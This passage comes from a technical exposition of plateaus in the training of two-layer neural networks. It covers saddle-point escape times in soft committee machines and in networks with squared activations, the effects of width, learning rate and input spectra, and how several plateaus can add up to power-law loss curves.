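The factor multiplying r comes from the R² under the square root, which is there only because the activation is curved. If the units were linear, only the sum of their weight vectors would matter and nothing would push them apart. Inserting the fixed-point values gives exponential growth, r ∝ e^(ηα/τ), with the time constant

τ = (π/2K) (2K−1)^½ (2K+1)^(3/2)

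For large K this is close to 2πK. The plateau is a strict saddle, with |λ| = 1/τ in the escape-time formula.

The error does not change to first order in r either. The student-teacher overlaps enter the error as a sum over all pairs of units, and at the symmetric point every pair has the same weight in that sum, so the contributions of the K growing overlaps and the K(K−1) shrinking ones cancel. The error decreases only at second order, by K²r²/(2τ(K−1)) in the quadratic approximation near a saddle, which is 0.104r² for K = 3. It is 0.05% below the plateau at r = 0.01 and 5% below at r = 0.1. The drop becomes visible only at this later point, so nearly all the progress towards separating the units happens while the error looks constant.

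This also limits the use of cosine similarities between student units as a check for a saddle. They barely change while r first grows, because Q and C do not change to first order, so the rising gradient norm is the better early signal.

| Hidden units K = M | Plateau error | τ | Extra α for each tenfold smaller initial asymmetry, at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 15.2 | 350 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 21.7 | 500 |
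| 5 | 0.036 | 34.4 | 790 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 65.9 | 1,520 |

### A worked example with three hidden units

Take K = M = 3 and η = 0.1. The asymmetry grows by a factor of e every τ/η ≈ 217 units of α. If the plateau ends at r = 0.1, its length is 217 ln(0.1/r₀), where r₀ is the asymmetry with which the student arrives. These are estimates from the linearised theory:

- With r₀ = 0.01, the plateau lasts about 500.
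- With r₀ = 10⁻¹², it lasts about 5,500.

A random student with N = 10,000 inputs starts with an asymmetry r₀ of about 1/√N = 0.01. A plateau of length α = 500 then lasts five million examples. With a million inputs, r₀ is about 0.001 and the plateau length is about 1,000, which is a billion examples. Of this 200-fold increase, a factor of 100 arises because α is the number of examples divided by N, and only a factor of 2 comes from the plateau being longer in α.

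Saad and Solla drew their initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹², which gives a clear but unrealistic plateau in the equations. *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks* (Barber, Saad and Sollich, 1996) calculates how far a network with finite N departs from the averaged equations. The departures are largest when the units begin to specialise, and they diverge as the start approaches perfect symmetry. In an example with two student units and one teacher unit, the network needed more than 25η inputs to keep the correction to the error below 10% from an asymmetric start, and more than 50,000η from a nearly symmetric one.

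The random examples disturb the overlaps by an amount of order √(η/N), which is about 0.003 for N = 10,000 and η = 0.1. A real network of that size would therefore leave the plateau at a time of about 750, even if its start were perfectly symmetric.

The linearised estimate also ignores what happens to the asymmetry on the way to the plateau. Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler, in *Transient dynamics of on-line learning in two-layered neural networks* (1996), absorbed this into a constant. Their heuristic formula for the plateau length is

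(τ/η) · (D − ½ ln σ² + ½ ln N)

where σ² is the variance of the initial student weights and D is a number of order one that depends on the variances at the start and on the plateau. Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau for the same reason as more inputs, since both reduce the initial overlaps. Their numerical solutions also showed that a run can have several plateaus, depending on K, M and η. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a review from the late 1990s, takes over their picture of the plateau as a fixed point with one weakly repelling direction.

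Training is likely to pass through several plateaus when the teacher units differ in importance. Saad and Solla found that the student units then leave the symmetric state one after another, starting with those that imitate the most important teacher units. When the teacher units are equally important, the student units all leave together.

### The learning rate

For small η, the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to η, which agrees with Saad and Solla's numerical solutions. Larger learning rates also raise the error on the plateau. The noise from single examples gives each student vector a random component perpendicular to all the teacher vectors, which adds an amount Δ to its squared length. For K = 3 the error rises by about 0.81Δ, so Δ = 0.01 raises it from 0.020 to 0.028.

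Above a maximum learning rate, the student no longer converges to the teacher at all. To first order in 1/K, Saad and Solla's expression for it simplifies to

η_max = √3 π/K

or about 1.8 for K = 3. The learning rate can therefore shorten the plateau only within a range that narrows as the network gets wider. Since τ grows in proportion to K and η_max shrinks in proportion to 1/K, the shortest plateau that this route allows grows roughly as K².

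### What determines the final error

When K = M and η is below η_max, the error decays exponentially to zero at a rate that depends on η and the curvature at the optimum, not on the initial asymmetry. For K = 3 and small η, the second derivatives at the optimum give a decay of about e^(−0.087ηα), so at η = 0.1 the error falls tenfold about every 260 units of α. Runs that start at r₀ = 0.01 and r₀ = 10⁻¹² both decay to zero error this way, the second about 5,000 units later in the averaged equations, so here the saddle delays learning but does not change the result.

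If the student has fewer units than the teacher, the loss again drops after the plateau, but the error settles at a value proportional to M − K. To order 1/K² it is

ε = (M−K)/(24πK²) · [4K²(π−3) + 4K(2√3−3) + 1]

For K = 3 and M = 4, the plateau is at an error of about 0.029 and the final error is about 0.017. The final error stays above zero because the network has too few units, and a shorter plateau would not reduce it.

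A fixed learning rate adds a further error proportional to both η and M − K, so η must shrink for training to reach the minimum. Saad and Solla kept η constant until specialisation had begun, then tested schedules in which it falls as 1/(α − α₀)^z. These schedules converge for z between 0 and 1, and fastest at z = ½. Starting the decay during the plateau would prolong it, because the plateau's length is proportional to 1/η.

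### Students with more units than the teacher

In the original soft committee machine, the weights of surplus student units decay to zero. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, rescaled the student's output by √M/K so that all the units learn. With M = 2, they found that the plateau's height did not depend on K. Its length grew in proportion to K because the rescaling divides the effective learning rate by K. When they multiplied the learning rate by K, the curves for different widths coincided.

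Width does change how the error decays at the end of training. The decay is exponential when K = M, but only 1/α² when the student has surplus units. Richert and colleagues traced this to groups of student units that learn the same teacher unit. Shifting weight from one unit in a group to another barely changes the output, so the linearised equations have zero eigenvalues in those directions. Deviations along them shrink as 1/√α, and the error depends on their fourth power.

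The student still approaches the same perfect solution, but more slowly. If the teacher's labels contain noise, a wider student reaches a lower final error. With noise variance 0.01 and η = 1, the final error was roughly proportional to 1/K for K = 2, 4 and 6. None of this depends on how long the student spent on the plateau.

### The scale and spread of the inputs

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Yoshida and Okada, in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2019), generalised the overlap equations to inputs with any covariance matrix and showed that the learning curve depends only on the matrix's eigenvalues. They wanted to explain why plateaus are common in theory but rare in practice. Small ReLU networks plateaued when trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, but not when trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

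They solved the equations for K = M = 2, counting the student as on a plateau whenever the logarithm of the loss fell at less than half its final speed. When all the inputs had the same variance μ, smaller values of μ made the plateau longer and lower. Its length grew faster than 1/μ, the rate at which a linear network slows down.

In the linearised calculation, the asymmetry grows at a rate of about 2ημ³/(πK) when the input variance μ is well below one, so halving the variance makes the plateau about eight times as long. Small inputs keep the S-shaped units in the nearly straight part of their curve, where the units are interchangeable and little drives them apart. The compromise between the teacher units is then also nearly correct, so the error on the plateau is low.

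The mean eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST. Yoshida and Okada therefore suggest that MNIST runs may be on a plateau too long and too low to notice, though their evidence does not settle this.

They also split the input directions into two halves with different variances, keeping the mean variance at one. The further apart the two variances were, the shorter the plateau. If the growth rate rises as steeply with variance as in the calculation above, the high-variance directions speed up more than the low-variance ones slow down.

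Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, extended the analysis to covariance matrices with L distinct eigenvalues that fall off as 1/l^(1+β), closer to those of natural data. With two hidden units, 1,024 inputs and β = 1, the plateau shortened as L increased and eventually disappeared. For large L and M, the time constant of the escape is of order M²/(ηL). The factor is M², rather than K as in Saad and Solla, because the outputs are divided by √M, which makes the gradients smaller.

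The same spread of eigenvalues slows the final convergence. The network learns directions with little variance late, and the exponential decay of the error becomes a power law, α^(−β/(1+β)), or 1/√α for β = 1. A task without a visible plateau can therefore take longer to reach a low error than one with a long plateau. The plateau's height and length also vary between random starts, even for very large N, because a few strong directions dominate the overlaps and their randomness does not average out.

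### ReLU units and other architectures

For ReLU, the average in the η² term has no known closed form, so earlier calculations covered only small learning rates. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, replaced that average with a series in Hermite polynomials. For two student units and two teacher units of unequal length, the resulting equations closely matched the average of ten simulations with 1,000 inputs at η = 1.

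As with S-shaped units, the plateau became shorter and higher as η increased. Above η ≈ 1.22, the error rose for a while as the student saw more examples. The fixed point behind the plateau vanished at η ≈ 1.2545, and above η ≈ 1.2575 the weights and the error grew without limit. The learning rate that removes this saddle is only about 0.2% below the one that makes training diverge, so it would be impractical to tune η to fall between them.

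Symmetries other than the exchange of hidden units produce the same kind of plateau. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026), the student's filter is longer than the teacher's, so the teacher's pattern fits at several positions within it. The student first reaches a state that is symmetric between mirrored positions. For inputs of dimension D, it begins with an asymmetry of order 1/√D and leaves this state after a time of order log D. If it started exactly symmetric, it would stay there forever under the averaged equations. When the two filters have the same length, the only solution is symmetric, so the student reaches it without breaking the symmetry.

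Conversely, anything that makes the units different from the start weakens the plateau. West and Saad (1998), in *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks*, found that the plateau nearly disappears when the units have adjustable biases and the task requires the biases to differ between units.

The number of overlaps grows with the number of hidden units, so the fixed-K calculation does not directly apply to networks whose width is comparable to N. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies one-pass training of such networks and finds that the student learns different parts of the teacher one after another.

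### Plateaus that more training does not end

All the calculations so far assume an endless supply of new examples. With a fixed dataset, the student can remain unspecialised however long it trains. Physicists study this case by calculating the equilibrium state, the state a student reaches after unlimited training with a given level of noise.

*Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) did this for ReLU networks with very noisy training. Its control variable is also called α, but here it measures dataset size, as the number of examples per student weight multiplied by an inverse temperature that is small when the noise is strong. When α is below about 2π, the student units remain interchangeable, and in a large network the error stays near 0.09. Above that value the units specialise, and the error eventually falls as 1/(2α). *Continuous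 Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds that with less noise, specialisation sets in at a smaller dataset size.

The sharp transition occurs only when the teacher has far fewer units than the network has inputs. When the number of teacher units is a sizeable fraction of N, the error decreases smoothly as the dataset grows. When student, teacher and input all have the same size, the error stays at about 0.01 however much data is used. Afanah and Rosenow attribute this to student vectors that are effectively random but together span the whole input space. Their formula for the error drops higher-order terms in the overlaps, so it is reliable up to the transition but less reliable far beyond it.

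*Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* compared equilibrium theory with simulations of stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set. At small learning rates, the theory matched the simulated plateaus quantitatively, which suggests that real training does come near the equilibrium states. A student network stuck in this way needs more examples or less noise to escape, and the time constant τ cannot be used to estimate when it will.

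## Calculating the plateau of a network with squared activations

If each hidden unit squares its input instead of passing it through an S-shaped curve, the loss becomes a polynomial in the overlaps, and a few lines of algebra give the length of the plateau for any number of hidden units. Bocchi and colleagues did this calculation for one-pass SGD and found that adding hidden units shortens the plateau very little.

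Their student has p hidden units and their teacher has p* (K and M in the soft committee machine). For an input x with N independent Gaussian components of variance one,

student output = (1/p) Σ (w_k·x)²,  teacher output = (1/p*) Σ (w*_l·x)²

The teacher vectors w*_l have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The overlap between a student vector and a teacher vector is ρ_kl = w_k·w*_l, and the overlap between two student vectors is Q_kk′ = w_k·w_k′. The loss L is the mean squared error, without the factor ½ that Saad and Solla used.

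The student's output is an average over p units, so the gradient for each unit has a factor 1/p. Bocchi and colleagues searched numerically for the learning rate that ends the plateau with the fewest examples. For p* = 3, this rate grew in proportion to p, which cancels the factor. All times below therefore assume a learning rate η = pη₀ with η₀ small. Time is t = η₀α, where α is the number of examples divided by N.

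### One matrix instead of many weights

The student's output is the quadratic form xᵀAx, where A = (1/p) Σ w_k w_kᵀ, and the teacher's is xᵀA*x with A* built in the same way. For Gaussian inputs, xᵀ(A − A*)x has mean tr(A − A*) and variance 2 tr((A − A*)²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean:

L = 2 tr(Δ²) + (tr Δ)²,  with Δ = A − A*

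Multiplying out the traces leaves only overlaps, so the individual weights drop out.

As a function of A the loss is convex, as Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training*, point out, so a method that adjusted A directly would meet no saddle. Gradient descent adjusts the weights instead, which changes the speed at which A moves. When A and A* have the same eigenvectors, each eigenvalue a_i of A follows

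da_i/dt = 8a_i [(1 − tr A) + 2(a*_i − a_i)]

*Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) derives this equation, in other units, for students at least as wide as the input. The factor a_i in front causes the plateau, because a direction missing from the student's weights cannot grow and one that is only weakly present grows slowly.

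The trace term speeds up or slows down all the eigenvalues equally, but a*_i is 1/p* along teacher directions and zero elsewhere. While the eigenvalues are small, those along teacher directions therefore outgrow the others at a rate of 16/p*, which does not depend on the student's width.

### One teacher unit: phase retrieval

With p = p* = 1, the student has to find a single vector w* from the values of (w*·x)². This is phase retrieval, which arises in X-ray crystallography and astronomical imaging, where detectors record a signal's intensity but not its sign or phase. Because squaring removes the sign, the label has no correlation with the input. The target's information exponent, the lowest degree among the non-constant terms of its Hermite polynomial expansion, is therefore 2. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, explain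 that random starting weights are then close to a saddle and that the plateau lasts a time of order log N.

Let s = w·w be the student's squared length and u = w·w* its overlap with the teacher. The loss is

L = 3 − 2s + 3s² − 4u²

Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, list all the loss's stationary points. The origin is a local maximum, w* and −w* are the only minima, and every vector with u = 0 and s = 1/3 is a saddle. The loss is 4 for a random student of length one, 2.67 at the saddles and zero at the minima.

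Gradient flow gives

du/dt = 12u(1 − s),  ds/dt = 8s(1 − 3s) + 16u²

These equations become simpler for the cosine c = u/√s of the angle between student and teacher. The terms that contain the length cancel, leaving

dc/dt = 8c(1 − c²)

so c² follows the same logistic curve as the product of the two weights in the smallest example, with 16 in place of 2:

c² = 1 / (1 + (1/c₀² − 1) e^(−16t))

A random student with N inputs starts with an overlap c₀ of about 1/√N. It reaches c² = ½ at t = 0.58 with 10,000 inputs and at t = 0.86 with a million. Near the end of training, the loss is close to 4(1 − c²) and shrinks as e^(−16t) in both cases, so the only effect of the smaller initial overlap is a delay of 0.29.

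### Lengths, overlaps and solutions with several units

Training with several units goes through three phases. In the first, the student's overlaps with the teacher are negligible and only the lengths of its weight vectors change. Bocchi and colleagues start all the units at length one and perpendicular to each other. The common squared length Q then follows

dQ/dt = 8Q [1 − (p+2)Q/p]

and settles at Q = p/(p+2), which is 1/3 for one unit and 0.6 for three. A student that points in the wrong directions adds random variation to its output, and shorter weights reduce this variation at the cost of an output that is too small on average.

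The loss on the plateau follows from the trace formula:

L₀ = 2/p* + 2/(p+2)

The first term is the variance of the teacher's output, which is the error of a network that always predicts the average label. The second is the error from irrelevant variation in the student's output as the input changes, and it disappears as the student gets wider. For p = p* = 3, the loss falls from 1.33 at the start to 1.07 on the plateau.

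In the second phase the lengths stay fixed and the overlaps with the teacher grow:

dρ_kl/dt = (8/p*) ρ_kl

Each overlap grows on its own, without any influence from the other units, until the overlaps are no longer small. The overlaps between student units shrink at a rate of 16/(p+2). (The main text of the paper gives this rate a positive sign, but the appendix and the full equations imply decay.)

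The first phase does not delay the second. While the lengths change, ρ_kl/√Q already grows at a rate of exactly 8/p*, as the cosine does in phase retrieval, so the student starts turning towards the teacher at the first step. The overlap itself lags behind only because the weight vector gets shorter.

In the third phase the overlaps are large and the loss falls quickly to zero, if p is at least p*. Any rotation that mixes the student's units leaves A unchanged, so the solutions form a continuous set with pp* − p*(p*+1)/2 dimensions. For p* = 3, this is 3 when p = 3 and 12 when p = 6. Phase retrieval, by contrast, has two isolated solutions. The starting weights determine which solution the student reaches, but every solution has zero error.

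### The escape formula

The overlaps with the teacher enter the loss through a single term, −(4/(pp*)) Σ ρ_kl². Suppose that at the beginning of the plateau each of the pp* overlaps is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance ε². The sum then has the average value pp*ε², so both widths cancel from the prefactor. Since each squared overlap grows as e^(16t/p*), the loss falls by 4ε²(e^(16t/p*) − 1) on average. Dividing by the plateau height gives the formula of Bocchi and colleagues for the relative loss reduction:

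(L₀ − L(t)) / L₀ = 4ε² (e^(16t/p*) − 1) / (1 + 2/p* − p/(p+2))

The denominator equals L₀, and the student's width p appears only there. A wider student has more units that could start close to a teacher vector by chance, but each unit contributes only 1/p of the output, and the two effects cancel.

If the plateau ends when the loss has fallen by 10%, then for a teacher with three units (p = 3) and ε = 0.01, the exponential has to reach 1 + 0.1 × 1.067/0.0004 ≈ 268. Its logarithm is 5.59, and multiplying that by 3/16 gives t = 1.05.

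| Student units p | Plateau loss | t at ε = 0.01 (N ≈ 10,000) | t at ε = 0.001 (N ≈ 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.88 |
| Very many | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

Doubling the width shortens the plateau by 3%, and unlimited width shortens it by 8%. With three hidden units, a hundred times as many inputs lengthens the plateau by 0.86, or 82%, measured in units of N/η₀ examples. With η₀ = 0.01, the plateau lasts about a million examples at N = 10,000 and 191 million at N = 1,000,000. The number of examples is again proportional to N, apart from a factor that grows only logarithmically with N.

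The length of the plateau depends much more on the number of teacher units than on the number of student units. With p = 6 and ε = 0.01, raising p* from 3 to 6 lengthens the plateau from 1.02 to 1.87.

The formula counts time from the beginning of the plateau. Counting from the first example instead adds about 0.10 for p = 3 and 0.05 for p = 6, because the overlaps shrink along with the weight vectors while their lengths settle. The greater width then shortens the time by 6% instead of 3%, but the conclusion is the same.

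The plateau's length depends on whether the learning rate scales with the width. If both students train at η = 0.03, the one with six units needs α = 204 and the one with three needs 105, so doubling the width nearly doubles the plateau. The same thing happened in Richert and colleagues' soft committee machine. When a wider network seems to stay longer on a plateau, the first thing to check is whether its output has a factor of 1/p that the learning rate does not compensate for.

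### The flat surroundings of the saddle

Bocchi and colleagues also derived general formulas for the Hessian's eigenvalues on the plateau. The negative ones all equal −8/(pp*), and there are pp* of them, one for turning each student unit towards each teacher unit. Another p(p+1)/2 are positive and belong to changes in the units' lengths or in the angles between them. The rest are zero. The ratio of negative to zero eigenvalues is

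p* / (N − p* − p/2 − 1/2)

or about p*/N. The student's width changes it only slightly, and Bocchi and colleagues see this as the geometric counterpart of the small effect of width on the escape time.

Most of the zero eigenvalues belong to directions that turn a student unit towards a part of the input space that neither network uses. Moving in these directions leaves the loss unchanged to second order, so the slope along them doesn't help locate the teacher. Only the component of the student's displacement along the few descending directions drives it away from the saddle.

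The eigenvalue −8/(pp*) does not depend on N, so a given displacement towards the teacher grows equally fast with a hundred inputs as with a million. Adding inputs does make the first displacement smaller. A thousand times as many inputs makes the descending directions a thousand times rarer, but for p* = 3 it adds only (3/16) ln 1,000 ≈ 1.3 to the escape time. The rarity of these directions is therefore a sign that random starts lie close to the saddle, but it is a poor measure of the delay.

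### Larger learning rates and noise

So far η₀ has been so small that the noise from single examples averages out. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, calculated what happens without this restriction for one teacher unit, with student vectors of fixed length. With one student unit, the overlap m follows

dm/dt = m [4(1 − 6γ)(1 − m²) − 2γσ²]

where γ is their learning rate and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Their loss is half the squared error, so the growth rate for small γ is 4 and not 8. Fixing the length does not change the result otherwise, since the cosine in phase retrieval grows in the same way whatever the length does.

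The 6γ term is the noise from single examples. It slows the growth and stops it at γ = 1/6, even when the labels are exact. Training needs the fewest examples at a learning rate of γ = 1/(12 + σ²), because smaller rates take more steps and larger ones produce more noise.

With more student units the noise partly averages out, so a wider network tolerates a larger learning rate. At the best learning rate for each width, with exact labels and 10,000 inputs, the formula of Arnaboldi and colleagues gives these numbers for a 10% loss reduction:

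| Student units | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 207,000 |
| 2 | 83,000 |
| 3 | 58,000 |
| 10 | 36,000 |
| Very many | 31,000 |

This much larger benefit is compatible with the few per cent in the small-learning-rate formula. Width hardly matters at equal η₀, but if each width gets its own best learning rate, extra units reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of up to about 6.7 here. The first two or three units bring most of the gain. Label noise reduces the benefit because it does not average out over units. At σ² = 1 the upper limit of the factor is 13/3, apart from a small change inside the logarithm. For every width, the number of examples still grows as N log N.

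Individual runs differ because the initial overlap is random. With one student and one teacher unit, averaging the loss over all starts and then solving for the escape time gives a shorter time than averaging the escape times, because a few runs that escape early dominate the average loss. Without noise, the difference is about 0.08 in the units used here, out of a total of around 0.5. When p and p* are both 3, there are nine overlaps and the difference is only about 0.02, so the escape formula describes a typical run well.

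Random fluctuations during training do not help the student escape unless it starts exactly perpendicular to the teacher, where the averaged equation would leave it forever. Arnaboldi and colleagues added these fluctuations to the equation as a diffusion term proportional to √(γ/N), and the escape times hardly changed in simulations with 3,000 inputs. Training the output weights as well did not visibly change the escape in their runs with 20 and 50 units, but it did change later training.

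With noisy labels, the learning rate that gives the quickest escape is too high for the end of training. A constant learning rate γ leaves an excess error of γσ²/(1 − 6γ), which is 1/7 at σ² = 1 and γ = 1/13. Lowering the learning rate after the escape removes this error, which comes from the step size and would be there even without a saddle.

### Students as wide as the input

The escape formula assumes that p is small compared with N. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied the opposite case, gradient flow on the expected loss with at least as many student units as inputs. Their student starts with A as the identity matrix, which makes its output far too large, so all of A's eigenvalues first drop together. The eigenvalues along the teacher's directions then recover and grow exponentially.

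They estimate that these eigenvalues reach the teacher's after a time ln(2N)/(2p* + 4), where p* is the number of teacher units. In their units, a teacher eigenvalue is 1 and the loss is a quarter of the mean squared error. For one teacher unit and N = 10,000, this time is 1.65. The eigenvalue equation seems to give a somewhat longer time. Once the trace has adjusted, which happens early, an eigenvalue along the teacher's direction grows exponentially relative to the others at a rate of 4, which gives ¼ ln N = 2.3.

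Converted to the convention used here, 2.3 becomes 0.58, the same as for a student with a single unit. The two match because the teacher's share has to grow by the same factor at the same rate. With ten thousand units, the weights fully represent the teacher's direction from the start, but it makes up only a ten-thousandth of the output. A single unit starts with a squared cosine of one ten-thousandth with that direction.

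Martin and colleagues solved the flow for any width, except for one function of time that has to be computed numerically. In their solution, a matrix exponential multiplies the starting weights and stretches their components along the teacher's directions by a factor of e^(8t/p*) relative to all other components. This matches the growth rate of the overlaps on the plateau, but the derivation no longer assumes that the overlaps are small.

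They also let p and p* grow in proportion to N, and training then takes a time proportional to N, as the rate 16/p* suggests. The logarithm disappears because such a wide student covers a sizeable part of the input space from the start. For p = N/2 and p* = N/4, the similarity between A and A* starts at about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training doesn't first have to amplify a tiny overlap.

### What extra width costs after the plateau

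Surplus units slow the end of training. Martin and colleagues proved that the loss decays exponentially when p = p* < N, but obtained only a 1/t² decay when the student has more units than the teacher. Surplus units also slow the end of training in the soft committee machine.

This follows from the eigenvalue equation. An eigenvalue for a surplus direction has the target a*_i = 0, so near the solution its rate of change is proportional to −a_i². The eigenvalue therefore shrinks as 1/t, and the loss depends on its square.

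For a teacher with three hidden units, the loss of a student with three hidden units falls by a factor of e every 3/16 of a time unit, so it takes about 1.7 time units to fall from 1 to 0.0001. With six hidden units, the equation gives a loss of about 0.015/t² after the plateau, and reaching 0.0001 takes about 12 time units. The two students learn at roughly the same pace until the loss reaches 0.01. The wider student therefore saves 0.03 time units on the plateau but takes about ten time units longer at the end if the task requires a very low error.

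As in the soft committee machine, a student with fewer units than the teacher never reaches zero error. With squared activations, this is because A cannot have enough non-zero eigenvalues.

### Inputs with unequal variances

Braun and colleagues replaced the equal input variances in phase retrieval with variances that fall off as i^(−a), where i numbers the input directions and a > 1. The equations for s and u then no longer close, because the rate of change of each overlap depends on another overlap that weights the input directions differently, and so on without end.

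The escape still takes time of order log N, but the growth is faster when a is larger. After the escape, s and u take time of order δ^(−2a/(a−1)), up to a logarithm, to come within δ of their final values. At a = 2 the exponent is 4, so halving δ multiplies this time by about 16. Worschech and Rosenow found the same trade-off for S-shaped units.

Directions with small variance contribute little to the loss, so a student can leave the plateau in the loss while most of its weights are still wrong. In runs with 1,000 inputs, the distance between the student's and the teacher's weights barely changed while s and u were approaching their final values.

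### A fixed set of examples

Width has a second, larger benefit when gradient descent reuses a fixed set of examples. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proved for phase retrieval that, if the student has at least N units, the training loss can have the teacher as its only minimum once there are more than 2N examples. In their simulations, gradient descent then found the teacher. Numerical experiments suggest that with a single student unit, gradient descent needs about 7N examples.

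The extra units therefore reduce the amount of data needed to find the teacher, even though they barely shorten the plateau. The same holds when the teacher is wide. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) let the student's and teacher's widths grow in proportion to N and the number of examples in proportion to N². The number of examples needed for perfect recovery depends on both widths, and a student that is too narrow ends at a higher training loss.

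## Polynomial networks with many features or higher degree

As in the soft committee machine, a student with squared activations passes through several plateaus when the teacher's units differ in strength. The sum of many plateaus can look like a smooth curve with no plateau. Ben Arous and colleagues calculated when this happens.

The teacher is a weighted sum of squares along many perpendicular directions, called features. Feature j has strength j^(−a), so at a = 1 the tenth feature is a tenth as strong as the first. The input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the student has w units with squared activations.

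### Why the student learns each feature late

Let g_j measure how much of feature j lies in the space spanned by the student's weight vectors, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). If the features do not interfere with each other, gradient flow gives

dg_j/dt = κ j^(−a) g_j (1 − g_j)

where the rate κ is the same for all features. This is the logistic equation of the two-weight example, with a growth rate proportional to the feature's strength. A random student starts with g_j ≈ w/d, so g_j reaches one half at

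t_j = (j^a / κ) ln(d/w)

For a fixed width, this time is proportional to j^a log d.

The features do interfere, because the numbers g_j form the diagonal of a matrix whose other entries couple them. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that a larger starting matrix leads to a larger matrix at every later time. They then bounded the actual starting matrix above and below by diagonal matrices, for which the features evolve separately. Both bounds give the same t_j when d is large.

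In the limit of large d, the student learns each feature in a sudden step, but in networks of ordinary size the steps are more gradual. With d = 10,000 and w = 10, the wait for feature j lasts 6.9 units of j^a/κ, and the rise of g_j from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 of the same units. At a = 1, g_10 is therefore rising while the student learns features 7 to 13.

### How the steps add up to a power law

Scale the loss so that it starts at 1, and measure time in units of the wait for the first feature. Learning feature j then removes a share of the loss proportional to j^(−2a), at time j^a. By time t the student has learned the first t^(1/a) features. The strengths it still lacks add up to

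Σ j^(−2a) over j > t^(1/a) ≈ t^(−(2a−1)/a) / (2a−1)

A student with w units can hold only w features, so the loss cannot fall below the same sum taken over j > w. For a above ½, the loss is therefore, up to constant factors,

t^(−(2a−1)/a) + w^(−(2a−1))

The first term is the transient, and more training removes it. The second is the asymptotic error, which equals the lowest loss any student with w units can reach, so only a wider student can reduce it. The saddles in this model therefore delay learning but don't raise the final loss.

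At a = 1 the two terms are 1/t and 1/w. Summing the series exactly for a teacher with very many features gives:

| Time, just after | Loss with 10 student units | Loss with 100 student units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.006 |

All the plateaus at a = 1 have the same length, but on the usual logarithmic axes the plateau between times 10 and 11 is about a seventh as wide as the one between times 1 and 2. This and the blurring make the later part of the curve look straight, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that training avoided saddles. A finished run with 10 units can also have the same loss as a run with 100 units that is on the plateau before its eleventh feature, and only further training can distinguish them.

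The unit of time contains a factor √w because the student's output is scaled by 1/√w. As in the earlier examples, wider students appear to learn more slowly unless the learning rate compensates.

For a below ½, the strengths fall off so slowly that no small group of features dominates. The student needs a width proportional to the number of teacher units, r, and a time of order r log d. The loss falls as 1 − C t^((1−2a)/a), where C is a constant, until it reaches zero or the floor 1 − (w/r)^(1−2a). At a = ⅓, the loss falls linearly with time. At a = ¼, the loss of a student half as wide as the teacher stops falling at 0.29. At a = 0, the student learns all the features together, and the loss again has a single plateau.

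One-pass SGD follows the same curves if the learning rate is small enough. When a is above ½, it needs about d examples, apart from powers of log d, whereas kernel methods, which fit fixed functions of the input, need about d². The proof covers a modified SGD that keeps the student's weight vectors perpendicular and fits their lengths at the end. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that ordinary SGD behaves the same way. Their simulation with 3,200 inputs and 2,400 teacher units at a = 1 also produced a power law.

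Large language models show similar power laws in the amount of data and the size of the model. One proposed explanation is a sum of many hidden plateaus. The calculation proves that such a sum can produce a power law, but not that it does so in language models.

### Higher degree and the information exponent

The overlap between student and teacher grows exponentially from the start with squared activations, but it can grow far more slowly with activations of higher degree. The information exponent determines how slowly.

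When z is Gaussian, the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on are uncorrelated, and every reasonable function of z is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The information exponent k is the lowest degree among the polynomials with nonzero weight in this sum. It is 2 for phase retrieval. It is 1 for z³, because z³ is the sum of z³ − 3z and 3z, and it is 3 for z³ − 3z alone.

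Take a student and a teacher with one unit each, the same activation and weight vectors of length one, and let m be their overlap. The Hermite terms of degree j contribute to the loss an amount proportional to 1 − m^j. Near m = 0 the lowest power dominates, so the loss is a constant minus a multiple of m^k, and gradient flow gives

dm/dt = c m^(k−1)

for some constant c. A random start has m of about 1/√d. Integrating from there to m = ½ gives the escape time:

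- k = 1: dm/dt is constant, so t ≈ 1/(2c) for any d. There is no saddle at m = 0.
- k = 2: t = (1/c) ln(√d/2). The loss curves downwards at m = 0, as at a strict saddle.
- k = 3: t = (1/c)(√d − 2). The curvature at m = 0 is zero, as at a higher-order saddle.
- k = 4: t = (1/2c)(d − 4). The curvature is zero here too.

For k above 2, the escape time is of order d^((k−2)/2). Deep linear networks follow the same power law, with the number of layers in place of k and the starting size of the weights in place of 1/√d. With c = 1 and 10,000 inputs, the escape times for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.5, 3.9, 98 and 4,998. With a million inputs, they are 0.5, 6.2, 998 and 499,998.

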